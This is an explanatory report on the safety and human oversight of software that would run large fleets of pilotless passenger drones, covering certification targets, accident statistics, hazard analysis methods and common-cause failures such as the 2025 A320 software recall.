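# Safety and oversight of AI systems that manage large fleets of autonomous passenger drones

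## What a passenger-drone fleet is and which software controls it

A passenger drone is an aircraft that carries people and flies without a pilot on board. The designs now flying are small and electric, and take off and land vertically. The trade press groups them with piloted air taxis under the name eVTOL, short for electric vertical take-off and landing. A passenger-drone fleet is a set of these aircraft under common control, flying between vertiports, which are sites with one or more pads where the aircraft land, charge and pick up passengers. Nobody runs a large fleet yet. A city-wide service would have too many flights for people to plan one by one, so software would do most of the planning and nearly all of the flying, with people supervising.

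### The aircraft

The EH216-S, a two-seater from the Chinese company EHang, has gone furthest towards passenger service. It has no wing and 16 propellers, enough that the failure of one need not bring the aircraft down. Flight computers steer it by changing the speed of individual propellers. EHang's *The world’s first commercially operational pilotless human-carrying eVTOL aircraft* gives a maximum take-off weight of 620 kg, a range of 30 km and a maximum design speed of 130 km/h. eVTOL News' *EHang EH216-S (production model)* lists a range of 35 km and a flight time of 21 minutes, which fits the aircraft's cruise speed of 100 km/h. At that speed, EHang's 30 km would take 18 minutes. An operator also has to keep some battery in reserve for a diversion, so the longest trip it can sell is shorter than either range.

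Much of the safety problem comes from this small reserve. If its destination is closed, a drone of this type has a few minutes to reach another pad, whereas an airliner can circle or fly on to another city. The drone also has no wing to glide on if the battery runs out.

A full charge is slow by comparison, taking two hours according to EHang's *Passenger Transportation*. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, EHang (2026) reported that a battery-cooling vehicle had raised use to 12 to 15 flights per aircraft per day. Twelve full charges would take 24 hours, so if the two-hour figure still holds, those flights use only part of the battery.

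### One trip from booking to landing

Passengers book flights through an app, as the public can already do in the Chinese city of Hefei, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026). In a large service, the request would go to the fleet manager, the software that assigns aircraft to trips, routes, charging and landing pads. It would choose a departure time, an aircraft with enough charge and a free pad at the destination.

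The fleet manager then sends the flight plan to a traffic management service, often run by another organisation, which coordinates the flights of several operators in shared airspace. The service compares the plan with others for the same airspace and accepts it, delays it or sends it back for a different route. Removing conflicts between flight plans before take-off is called strategic deconfliction.

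Once the passenger has boarded, the onboard flight-control computers take over. They set the rotor speeds, keep the aircraft level and hold it on its route. EHang uses several flight-control systems with a voting mechanism, so that the others can override one that produces a wrong output.

A headwind or a late departure can make a flight deviate from its plan, so two flights that were planned to stay apart may converge. Tactical separation software keeps aircraft a set distance apart by changing their speed, height or heading in flight. It can run on the ground or on the aircraft. If it fails, collision avoidance software makes a last manoeuvre seconds before a possible collision. This software has to run on board because there is no time to wait for an instruction over a radio link.

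If a component fails mid-flight on the EH216-S, an onboard fail-safe system that monitors the aircraft's health decides whether to continue or make an emergency landing. EHang also surveys routes and stores alternatives in advance, and its command-and-control system on the ground can switch the aircraft to one of these. Staff at the command centre can take remote control over a 4G or 5G mobile link and land the aircraft at the nearest available place. EHang does not specify in its two product descriptions which decision prevails if the aircraft and the centre disagree. Staff can probably resolve such conflicts as they arise with a handful of aircraft in a park, but a large fleet would need a fixed rule.

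In a normal arrival, the aircraft uses visual positioning to land on the pad. The charger exchanges data with the battery's management system. The fleet manager can then count the aircraft as available for another trip or keep it on the ground.

### The layers of control

The steps of the trip belong to different layers, which work at very different speeds. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

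| Layer | What it decides | Time it has | Role of machine learning, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control, on board | Rotor speeds, holding the route, landing after a fault | Fractions of a second to seconds | EHang describes voting and preset logic |
| Collision avoidance, on board | The last manoeuvre before a possible collision | Seconds | Research proposals |
| Fleet manager | Aircraft, routes, charging and pads | Minutes to hours; less in an emergency | Research proposals, tested in simulation |
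| Traffic management service | Conflicts between operators' plans; in some designs, tactical separation | Minutes before take-off, tens of seconds in flight | Research proposals, tested in simulation |
| Human supervisors | Whether to step in, divert or land an aircraft | Seconds to minutes | People decide |
| Air traffic control | Clearances in controlled airspace | Seconds to minutes | People decide |

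Human supervisors work for the operator and watch its aircraft from the ground. Air traffic controllers work for the public airspace system and keep all aircraft apart in controlled airspace, such as the area around a large airport, largely by talking to pilots. A passenger drone has no pilot, so either a supervisor answers the controller or the traffic management service relays the controller's instructions as data.

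Early versions of that service exist. EHang has connected its flight-management platform to the Hefei government's city-level flight service system. In the United States, the software company SkyGrid offers a ground-based system meant to work with aircraft from any manufacturer.

Machine learning plays a smaller part in this software than the marketing suggests. A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules. EHang uses the word "intelligent" freely, but it describes the way its fail-safe system picks a route as preset algorithm logic. Its visual positioning may well contain a trained image recogniser, though EHang does not specify. Such a recogniser would estimate where the pad is, which is a much narrower job than choosing where to land.

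Learned methods for running a fleet appear in the research literature. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Urban Air Mobility*, reviewed work on communication and traffic management for city aircraft. One of the scheduling methods they cover, by Park and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The aircraft train together with shared information, then each acts on its own. Park and colleagues tested the method in simulation on real vertiport maps. Rigas and colleagues solved a similar scheduling problem without learning, using integer linear programming, a standard way of finding the best assignment under fixed constraints. To keep aircraft apart, Wu and colleagues searched through possible future moves, using statistical models to narrow down the manoeuvres considered. A learned fleet manager is one option among several, and none of these results comes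 from a fleet carrying passengers.

Companies plan to use more machine learning. Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026) announced that SkyGrid's software and the flight autonomy of Wisk, a Californian developer of passenger drones, would be combined with ZEE, an AI foundation model built by the air-taxi company Archer. The announcement describes a planned product, but it does not establish that a learned model will fly passengers.

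### Pre-programmed flight and autonomous decisions

News reports and company releases often call an aircraft autonomous when it follows a route that someone loaded beforehand. The headline of Africanews' *Japan* uses the words "autonomous air taxi" for an EH216-S that carried one passenger 380 metres along a runway in Yamanashi Prefecture on a pre-programmed route. When the same model flew in public in Hong Kong in August, EHang (2026) described it in one sentence as using pre-programmed routes and autonomous flight control.

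Both descriptions can be true, because holding a route in gusty wind takes constant automatic correction, but an autopilot does that too. EHang's system goes further by choosing a stored alternative when something goes wrong, though engineers can still list the alternatives and check each one before the flight. Fully autonomous decision-making means that the software works out a new course of action for a situation nobody listed, so engineers can't test it by going through a list. An example is finding a route around a storm to a pad that three other aircraft also need.

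Software can also be autonomous without using machine learning. The scheduler from Rigas and colleagues generates its own plans, but it follows rules that people wrote. A trained network, by contrast, might only recognise landing pads.

Large fleets may keep using pre-programmed routes. A city could run its drones like a railway, with fixed routes and timed departures, which would make the system less flexible but easier to check. The software would still need to handle a vertiport closure that makes the timetable unworkable.

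### What existed in December 2026

Pilotless two-seaters were in trial service in China, but no operator anywhere was carrying passengers with a fleet of close to a thousand aircraft. EHang advertises the EH216-S as commercially operational, and it holds the Chinese certificates for the aircraft and its operators. Its August results, however, describe 17 months of trial operations at two sites, Guangzhou and Hefei. The first point-to-point route had only entered internal trials, at the company's Guangzhou headquarters. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) gives a company executive's count of more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. When 吴 visited the Hefei site in mid-July, it did not yet have approval to sell tickets to the public. A piloted light-sport aircraft had had a major accident in China in late June, which made regulators more cautious about low-altitude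 flying in general and delayed the approval. In late November, *EHang Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site, still described regular paid service as delayed.

The trials are also limited to daytime flights in segregated, uncontrolled airspace over sparsely populated areas, according to Webull's *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026). Such limits define an operating domain, meaning the weather, airspace, traffic density and other conditions for which a system has been designed and tested. Segregated airspace keeps other traffic out, and no controller gives clearances in uncontrolled airspace. The Chinese flights therefore provide real evidence about the aircraft and its flight control, but rather weak evidence about the layers that would keep thousands of aircraft apart over a city.

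AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported that no electric air taxi, piloted or not, had a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the design approval that normally comes before commercial service. Nobody in the United States bought a ticket for an electric air taxi flight in 2026. The closest American counterpart to the EH216-S is Wisk's Generation 6, which first flew in December 2025. Unlike the EH216-S, it has a wing. Wisk designed it to fly itself under a supervisor on the ground. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft* describes a second aircraft in hover and low-speed tests, with the transition from vertical to wing-borne flight still to come.

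Archer bought Wisk and SkyGrid from Boeing in a sale that closed on December 1, 2026, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), which cited Archer's filing with the US securities regulator for the terms. Boeing became Archer's largest shareholder. SkyGrid, a supplier of traffic management, joins Archer's air-taxi and AI unit, so it now belongs to a company whose own aircraft may compete for the airspace.

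Some large published aircraft counts have little to do with passenger fleets. Archer (2026) says the deal adds more than 3,500 uncrewed aircraft in the field, but that figure includes aircraft from Insitu, which makes reconnaissance drones. EHang flew 22,580 small drones and 16 EH216-S aircraft at a televised gala in Hefei in February. That took impressive coordination, but the aircraft followed a choreography and had no passengers to deliver.

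### The example fleet

There is no large fleet to measure, so this report uses a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft, with 2,000 airborne at the peak. Each aircraft flies 2,000 hours a year and can stay airborne for at most 25 minutes at a time. All four figures are assumptions, and none comes from an operator.

Together, the aircraft fly 10 million hours a year. At the peak, the 2,000 airborne aircraft form almost two million pairs. Most pairs are too far apart to risk a collision, but some layer of software has to track the ones that aren't. If every pad closed at that moment, every aircraft would have to land somewhere within 25 minutes, and most would have to land sooner.

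The assumptions also go well beyond what the EH216-S does today. With no more than 2,000 aircraft in the air at once, 10 million hours a year requires at least 13.7 hours of flying every day, so the fleet would have to fly in the dark for part of the year. Each aircraft would fly about 5.5 hours a day, which would require 26 hours of charging a day if every 25 minutes of flight needed a two-hour charge. The example fleet therefore depends on faster charging or battery swapping.

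### Describing what can go wrong

Aviation engineers distinguish a failure, such as a rotor stopping, from a failure condition, which is a defined effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and its occupants, such as the aircraft being unable to hold its height. They rank failure conditions in order of increasing severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several aircraft, or several supposedly independent safeguards, together. For example, a group of voting computers can outvote one that breaks, but if they all run the same program with the same mistake, they all produce the same wrong answer, and so do the computers on every other aircraft with that program.

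A company must develop software and hardware with a degree of rigour, called the assurance level, that depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A, the strictest, applies if that effect would be catastrophic, and level E applies if a failure would not affect safety.

Flight control software belongs at level A because losing it can kill everyone on board. The right level for the fleet manager is less clear. If every aircraft can always land safely without it, a bad assignment only wastes time and money, and a lower level would be enough. But if a bad assignment can leave aircraft above a full vertiport with nearly empty batteries, the worst effect is catastrophic and the fleet manager also belongs at level A.

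## Setting a safety target for the whole fleet

A catastrophic failure condition has a numerical limit as well as an assurance level. For airliners, each such condition should occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies separately to each of perhaps a hundred conditions on one aircraft, although people often mistake it for the chance that the aircraft crashes. A city asked to accept 5,000 aircraft would also want to know how many crashes to expect in a year and how bad the worst one could be.

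### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on airliner systems, recounts the steps. The regulators took the chance of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents. That left all the systems together an allowance of one in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

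1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA has kept the number because airliners designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it warns that such values are not accident-rate goals. A manufacturer whose calculations meet the number still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

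The rule behind the number covers equipment installed on the aircraft. Other rules cover structural strength, jammed controls and engine parts that burst through their casing. Accidents caused by pilot error and bad weather fall mostly in the nine-tenths that the British regulators excluded.

A passenger-drone fleet fits this scheme badly. The fleet manager would probably run in a data centre, so a rule about installed equipment would not cover it. Software would also take over decisions that a pilot used to make, so systems could cause far more than a tenth of accidents. If systems caused nearly all accidents, a regulator who limited them to one accident in ten million hours would be requiring an aircraft about ten times safer than the Concorde calculation assumed. Limiting only the overall total to one in a million hours would let systems cause ten times as many accidents as before.

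Engineers can measure the rate at which worn bearings fail, but they can't do the same for programming mistakes, because a faulty program gives the same wrong output every time the same conditions arise. Regulators therefore rely on the assurance level to keep mistakes out of software, and nobody directly measures whether the software meets the one-in-a-billion failure rate.

### The European and American targets

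According to the trade publication The Air Current, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the airliner figure to any electric air taxi that carries paying passengers or flies over a congested area. EASA set this requirement in a special condition, *SC-VTOL-01*, which it wrote after reviewing more than 150 proposed designs. The FAA has asked for one in 100 million hours for aircraft like those made by the American company Joby, in line with its standard for helicopters of similar size.

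*Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, compares the documents and proposes its own target. Powered-lift aircraft take off vertically and then fly on a wing.

| Regulator and aircraft | Limit for each catastrophic condition, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, flights over congested areas | 1 in a billion | A |
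| FAA, 2024 draft, powered-lift for hire | 1 in 100 million | B |
| Brazil, 2025 proposal, powered-lift with 2 to 6 passengers | 1 in 100 million | A |
| FAA, existing guidance for small aeroplanes | 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, by weight | C or B |
| JARUS, an international group of drone regulators, for larger remotely piloted aircraft | 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion, by weight | B or A |

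The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) would have set stricter requirements for aircraft carrying passengers for hire. According to The Air Current, the FAA dropped that distinction from the final policy in 2026 and now sorts the aircraft into four levels based only on weight and number of seats.

Much of the transatlantic gap in safety targets comes from older helicopter rules, because each side has set a target consistent with what it already allows. ANAC notes that European rules mostly keep single-engine helicopters from carrying paying passengers over hostile congested areas, while Brazil and the United States let them fly over cities and consider this acceptably safe.

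ANAC used the Concorde arithmetic with different inputs. It found 2 to 5 fatal accidents per million flight hours in small commercial aircraft operations in Brazil and the United States. It rounded this up to 10 because it expected accidents with several deaths to be more frequent in small aircraft, and kept the assumption that systems cause one-tenth of accidents. It then assumed 100 catastrophic conditions, though it thought the true number was probably lower, and arrived at one in 100 million per flight hour. With the unrounded accident rate, the result would be 2 to 5 in a billion, which lies between the American and European figures. The rounding therefore accounts for a good part of the difference. The method also starts from today's accident rate, so it can justify requiring aircraft to be about as safe as existing charter flights, but not safer.

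Start-ups have the most to lose from the stricter target. The Air Current describes the target's safety benefit as debatable and argues that the cost of meeting it would favour Airbus and Boeing, which have more money and are in less of a hurry. The assurance level seems to be a smaller burden. ANAC cites estimates that level A costs 5 to 10% more than level B. At level A, people independent of the developers do more of the checking, and tests must show that each condition in a software decision can change the outcome on its own. ANAC judged this worthwhile for such complex aircraft, and it seems worthwhile for a fleet too, because every aircraft would run the same program.

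None of these targets applies directly to passenger drones. ANAC's reasoning depends on automation helping a pilot on board, and the EH216-S does not meet the American definition of powered-lift because it has no wings.

### From one aircraft to 5,000

The example fleet flies 10 million hours a year. If every aircraft met the European target of one catastrophic accident in 10 million hours, the city could still expect to lose about one aircraft a year to system failures alone.

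| Basis | Rate per flight hour | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One condition at the European limit | 1 in a billion | 1 accident in 100 years |
| 100 conditions, all at the European limit | 1 in 10 million | 1 a year |
| 100 conditions, all at 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 10 a year |
| Fatal accidents from all causes, small commercial aircraft in Brazil and the US | 2 to 5 in a million | 20 to 50 a year |

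The middle two rows are upper bounds, since many conditions in a sound design would stay well below their limits. The last row is an observed rate, but for piloted aircraft on very different flights. Even so, a rate that people accept from a few scattered charter companies would produce a crash every week or two in a large fleet.

If accidents happen independently at an average of one a year, the chance of having none in a given year is 37%, but the chance of having none in five years is less than 1%. A city willing to accept one accident a decade would need to hold the total accident rate to one in 100 million flight hours, or one in ten billion for each of 100 failure conditions. Component reliability is only part of what keeps a flight safe, so the city could also cut the number of flights or ground the fleet in bad weather.

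### Per hour, per trip or per year

EASA, the FAA and ANAC set their limits per flight hour. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* defends this practice by arguing that time exposed to a risk is the measure that relates most closely to people's lives. Measuring by the hour also suits engineers, because many components wear out with use.

Passengers, however, buy trips rather than flight hours. If an average trip lasts 15 minutes, one accident in ten million hours is one in 40 million trips. An eight-hour airline flight at the same hourly rate carries 32 times the risk per trip, so an air-taxi company compares much better with airlines per trip than per hour. But the passenger drone makes four take-offs and four landings in each hour of flight. If most of its risk lies in these, each must be much safer than an airliner's to meet the same hourly limit.

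An annual figure is useful for frequent passengers because it adds up the risk of all their trips. A commuter who takes 500 of these trips a year spends 125 hours in the air. At one accident in 10 million flight hours, the commuter's yearly chance of death is about 1 in 80,000, if every accident kills everyone on board. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), set the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year and called risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The commuter's risk falls between the two. At one accident in a million hours, it would be 1 in 8,000, which is over the limit.

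City authorities have the most reason to want a fleet-wide annual limit on crashes, since a limit per flight hour or per trip lets the number of crashes grow with traffic. Operators have reason to oppose an annual limit, because it could stop a company from expanding even if each of its flights was becoming safer, and two companies sharing a city would have to divide the allowance. A sensible arrangement would use a limit per flight hour to judge the aircraft and an annual limit to decide how many may fly.

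### People on the ground

A target based on passengers leaves out people on the ground. It also leaves out empty aircraft flying to their next pickup, which are as dangerous to pedestrians as occupied ones.

ANAC looked at 20 years of accidents in general aviation and small commercial operations and found that deaths on the ground came to about 2% of deaths on board. For the example fleet, with one accident a year and two people aboard, that would mean one death on the ground every 25 years.

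The real figure could well be higher. ANAC's data include flights over farmland, whereas a city fleet would spend most of its time above people. Electric air taxis are heavier than conventional aircraft with the same number of seats and up to 50% wider, so they hit harder than a comparable helicopter and are more likely to hit someone. A pilot can often glide or steer a failing aircraft towards open ground, but ANAC accepts that powered-lift aircraft are less able to do this. It decided that emergency-landing requirements made up for the difference and that ground risk alone did not justify a target ten times stricter. That judgement seems reasonable for a few piloted aircraft, but it is weaker for thousands of pilotless ones on fixed routes, which would expose the same neighbourhoods all day. People near a busy vertiport would need a separate limit on each person's yearly risk.

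Airliner practice offers little help here. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider people outside the aircraft where relevant, but its examples are ground crew and mechanics.

### A hundred accidents or one

Over a century, one fleet might lose a single aircraft each year, while another flies for decades without an accident and then loses 100 aircraft in one afternoon, for instance because of a faulty update. Both average one lost aircraft per ten million flight hours, so they count as equally safe under a target set per flight hour.

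A fleet that averages one accident a year has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing its first decade without one. A fleet that averages one disaster a century has about a 90% chance. Ten years of monitoring without an accident would therefore be strong evidence about the rate of ordinary crashes, but almost no evidence about the risk of a disaster.

Safety analysts in the chemical and nuclear industries distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones with an F-N curve, a graph of how often (F) an event kills at least a given number of people (N). Suppose one fleet loses one aircraft a year and another loses 100 at once every century, with two people on board each aircraft and no survivors. The first fleet's curve is at one event a year for one or two deaths, then drops to zero. The second fleet's curve stays at one event per century up to 200 deaths.

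A regulator can draw a limit across the graph. The Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The fleet that loses 100 aircraft together would exceed that limit by a factor of 50.

How steeply the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises is a matter of values. If an event with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, the limit allows roughly the same number of expected deaths from each size of disaster. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for industrial sites, which requires an event with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. Supporters of a steep line argue that a large disaster overwhelms hospitals and destroys public trust. Critics answer that a steep line can favour many small accidents over one large one even when the small ones kill more people in total.

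An F-N curve is also only as accurate as the frequencies used to draw it. There is no record of whole fleets failing together, so estimating how often that might happen means first finding what could cause it.

### What accident-free flying can prove

The simplest evidence of safety is a long record without accidents. Suppose that each flight has the same chance p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If p were higher, n flights would produce at least one accident more than 95% of the time. So after n flights without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

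EHang (2026) reported in June that its two certified operators had completed more than 3,000 flights since March 2025 with no accidents. That puts the upper bound on their accident rate at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. The company reports nearly 100,000 flights in total. If none of them ended in a catastrophic accident, the upper bound on the catastrophic accident rate is about 3 in 100,000 per flight.

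Even the larger total is too small to show whether EHang's aircraft are much safer or much more dangerous than a charter helicopter. If every flight had lasted 21 minutes, the longest flight time listed for the EH216-S, the total would be 35,000 hours and the bound about 1 in 12,000 hours. That is 17 to 43 times the fatal accident rate that ANAC found for small commercial aircraft. The rule of three also assumes that future flights will resemble past ones, but EHang's trial flights took place by day in airspace closed to other traffic.

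The counts also need outside checking. EHang supplied the numbers of both flights and accidents, and its June release cites no regulator's or investigator's record of incidents. A company executive has separately put passenger flights in Hefei alone at more than 5,000, which exceeds the June figure for both operators together. The two counts may cover different dates or kinds of flight. A published log of each flight's date, duration, number of people on board and outcome would resolve the discrepancy.

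Certification testing is also too short to show that accidents are very rare. In *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, the FAA expects at least 300 hours of operation as a baseline for testing function and reliability. This can expose a part that breaks often, but on their own, 300 hours without an accident only put the accident rate below about 1 in 100 hours.

A large fleet would gather evidence much faster. The example fleet would need less than two months without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe as the small commercial aircraft in ANAC's data. Showing that it met a target of one fatal accident in ten million hours would take 30 million hours without one, or three years. But a fleet that exactly met that target would have only a 5% chance of getting through those three years without a fatal accident. A fleet ten times safer would have about a 75% chance. Demonstrating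 a rate of one in a billion hours for a single failure condition would take 3 billion hours, or 300 years of flying by the example fleet.

### Whether other evidence can replace flight hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines possible shortcuts to this testing. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but it would take an impractical number of copies, since even 5,000 aircraft would need 300 years. Models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find bugs must extrapolate far beyond the data. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming this independence would take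 as much testing as measuring the final failure rate directly. Earlier experiments had already shown that separate teams make mistakes that cause their programs to fail on the same inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose someone starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate. If a system has then run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). After one year without failure, the chance of another is 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. A stronger prior belief in the system's reliability gives better odds, but Littlewood and Strigini could find no evidence, whether from careful development or from experience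 with similar systems, that would justify believing in a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. They accepted that some software might be that reliable, but argued that nobody could know it in advance.

In later Bayesian work, some of the same researchers and others looked for a weaker prior belief that people could defend. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo considered the probability that a program contains no dangerous fault at all. Engineers might be quite confident of this for a short program that they have checked exhaustively. Suppose that assessors are 90% sure of it before the first flight. After any period without a failure, the chance of an equally long period without one is then at least 97%, even under the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty program fails. Without the prior belief, that chance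 was 50%.

This helps when deciding whether to keep a fleet flying for another year. It is less useful for a decision about the next century, because the guaranteed figure falls towards 90% as the period grows, and a 10% chance of a fault shared by 5,000 aircraft is far too high. Peter Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) extended the approach to cases where confidence in a system starts modest and grows through safe operation. Early passengers would then face more of the uncertainty, which is a reason to start with few aircraft.

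All of these methods need a source of confidence other than flight hours. Mathematical proof and exhaustive testing could supply much of it for a small backup program that lands the aircraft. Confidence in a learned controller is harder to establish, because engineers often have no complete specification to check it against for faults. Each software update also creates a new program, and earlier flight hours count as evidence for it only to the extent that engineers can show the relevant behaviour did not change.

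## Finding the failures that can hit many aircraft at once

Engineers can learn little about rare disasters from flight hours, so they also have to look for them on paper, a process called hazard analysis. Aviation companies have long relied on two methods, functional hazard assessment and fault trees, and some now add a newer one, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Each method takes a different approach to a hazard such as the fleet manager sending two aircraft to the same pad at the same time.

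### Three analyses of a double-booked pad

In a functional hazard assessment, analysts list the system's functions, ask what happens if each one stops, goes wrong or happens at the wrong time, and rank the effect from minor to catastrophic. One function of the fleet manager is to give every arriving aircraft a free pad. If it gives none, the aircraft hovers and uses up its battery. If it gives two aircraft the same pad and a sensor detects the conflict, one of them breaks off its landing, which might rank as minor or major. If nothing detects the conflict, they collide, which is catastrophic. Any software that alone has to prevent this collision therefore belongs at level A.

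This does not explain how the double booking could happen. Analysts also tend to rank each failure condition assuming the rest of the system is working normally, although an aborted landing that is a nuisance when traffic is light could be fatal when the nearest pads are full. The highest rank on the scale is "catastrophic", so a collision at one vertiport is ranked the same as simultaneous collisions at a hundred.

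To build a fault tree, the analyst puts the collision at the top and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. Here the collision requires a double booking AND a pad sensor that misses the conflict AND a camera on the arriving aircraft that also misses it. The double booking could come from a corrupted database OR a lost message OR a supervisor's typing error. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND and, if they are small, adds them at an OR.

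Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet manager double-books one landing in 100,000, and that the pad sensor and the camera each miss one conflict in 1,000. The chance of a collision is then one in 100 billion per landing. With 15-minute trips, the example fleet makes 40 million landings a year, so it would have a collision once every 2,500 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent. Fog can blind the pad sensor and the camera together. It also makes aircraft divert, so double bookings become more likely just when the safeguards are weakest. An analyst who thinks of fog can add it to the tree, but nothing in the tree prompts anyone to think of it. Aviation engineers therefore do a separate common-cause analysis, checking every AND for shared power, location, software, suppliers and maintenance. Even then, analysts can easily overlook a double booking in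 which every part works, because a conventional tree consists mostly of failures and errors.

STPA, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as problems of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. In a drone fleet, the diagram shows that the fleet manager sends commands to aircraft, supervisors can override those commands, and position reports and pad sensors send information back. For every command, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Then they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things, such as out-of-date information.

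The command "land on pad 3" is unsafe if another aircraft is on the pad or on its way there. Two operators sharing a vertiport could cause this even when nothing malfunctions, if their fleet managers check pad 3 in the same second, both correctly find it free, and both send an aircraft. It could also happen if a supervisor diverts an aircraft with an overheating battery to pad 3 while the fleet manager, using data that are ten seconds old, books the pad for another. An aircraft's onboard fail-safe system might also pick the pad for an emergency landing without information about bookings.

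Every component in these scenarios could meet its own specification, so the remedy is a rule for the whole system. One authority holds the bookings for each pad, and an emergency landing overrides all other bookings. The analysis would also show that this rule can create a danger, because a displaced aircraft may no longer have enough charge to reach another pad.

STPA gives no probabilities, though. On a system of this size, it can produce hundreds of scenarios without indicating which deserve the most money, and it covers only the controllers and commands that the analysts put in the diagram. If they draw one vertiport and two aircraft, they will probably find the double booking but may miss that one delayed data feed could cause double bookings across the city. An operator would benefit from using all three methods and then asking how many other aircraft each cause they find could affect.

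### The arithmetic of shared causes

Redundancy is the usual answer to a component that fails too often. Suppose that a flight-control channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and that the aircraft has two, either of which can fly it alone. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels. The rate of these shared failures alone is:

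1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

That is a thousand times as often. The example fleet would have a double failure every year instead of once in 1,000 years.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. A third identical channel would cut the risk of all the channels failing independently to almost nothing, but the chance of a shared cause disabling them all would still be one in 10 million. Beta would have to be 0.01% to reduce that chance to one in a billion with these channels. In industrial plants, engineers commonly assume a beta between 1% and 10% for redundant hardware. For a programming mistake in channels that run the same program, beta can be close to 100%.

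Shared causes of sensor failure also raise the estimated risk of a collision at the double-booked pad. If 1% of the conflicts that one sensor misses have a cause that makes the other sensor miss them too, a collision happens about once in 230 years rather than once in 2,500.

The shared cause considered so far defeats the backup on only one aircraft. Suppose that each double failure destroys the aircraft, and that one in every hundred such events has a cause that reaches every aircraft in the air. If there is one event a year, 99 of the events in a century destroy one aircraft each. The other destroys every aircraft airborne at the time, which is about 1,140 on average. That one event accounts for 92% of the aircraft lost, so an analyst who leaves out the rarest 1% of events would miss most of the deaths.

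A fault present in every aircraft causes simultaneous failures only if its trigger reaches them all at once. If aircraft meet the trigger at random times, the accidents are spread out, and investigators have a chance to find the fault after the first one. They have no earlier accident to learn from when the trigger is simultaneous, such as a particular date or a message sent to every aircraft.

### Shared code

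Airbus dealt with a scattered fault in 2025. On October 30, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air between Cancún and Newark pitched down without a command and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people had minor injuries, according to the official record in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US National Transportation Safety Board cases. The computers that move the elevators and ailerons were running a new version of their software. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

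On November 28, Airbus told airlines to replace the software or the computer, and EASA and the FAA required the fix before the next passenger flight. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that some 6,000 aircraft were affected, about 60% of the A320-family fleet in service. Most only had to return to the previous software version. The worst case described in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) is an elevator movement that overstresses the aircraft's structure. The replaced update was itself meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

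The trigger is still in dispute. The newsletter Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* checked the day's radiation data and found it unusually quiet. The Belgian solar data centre, in SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, thinks a single high-energy particle most likely flipped a bit in the computer. This does not require a solar storm, because such particles also arrive from outside the solar system. Regulators have long required aircraft electronics to tolerate flipped bits. An engineer guessed in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that the protection of some data in the new software version may have failed. The NTSB record lists the software's design only as a possible contributing factor.

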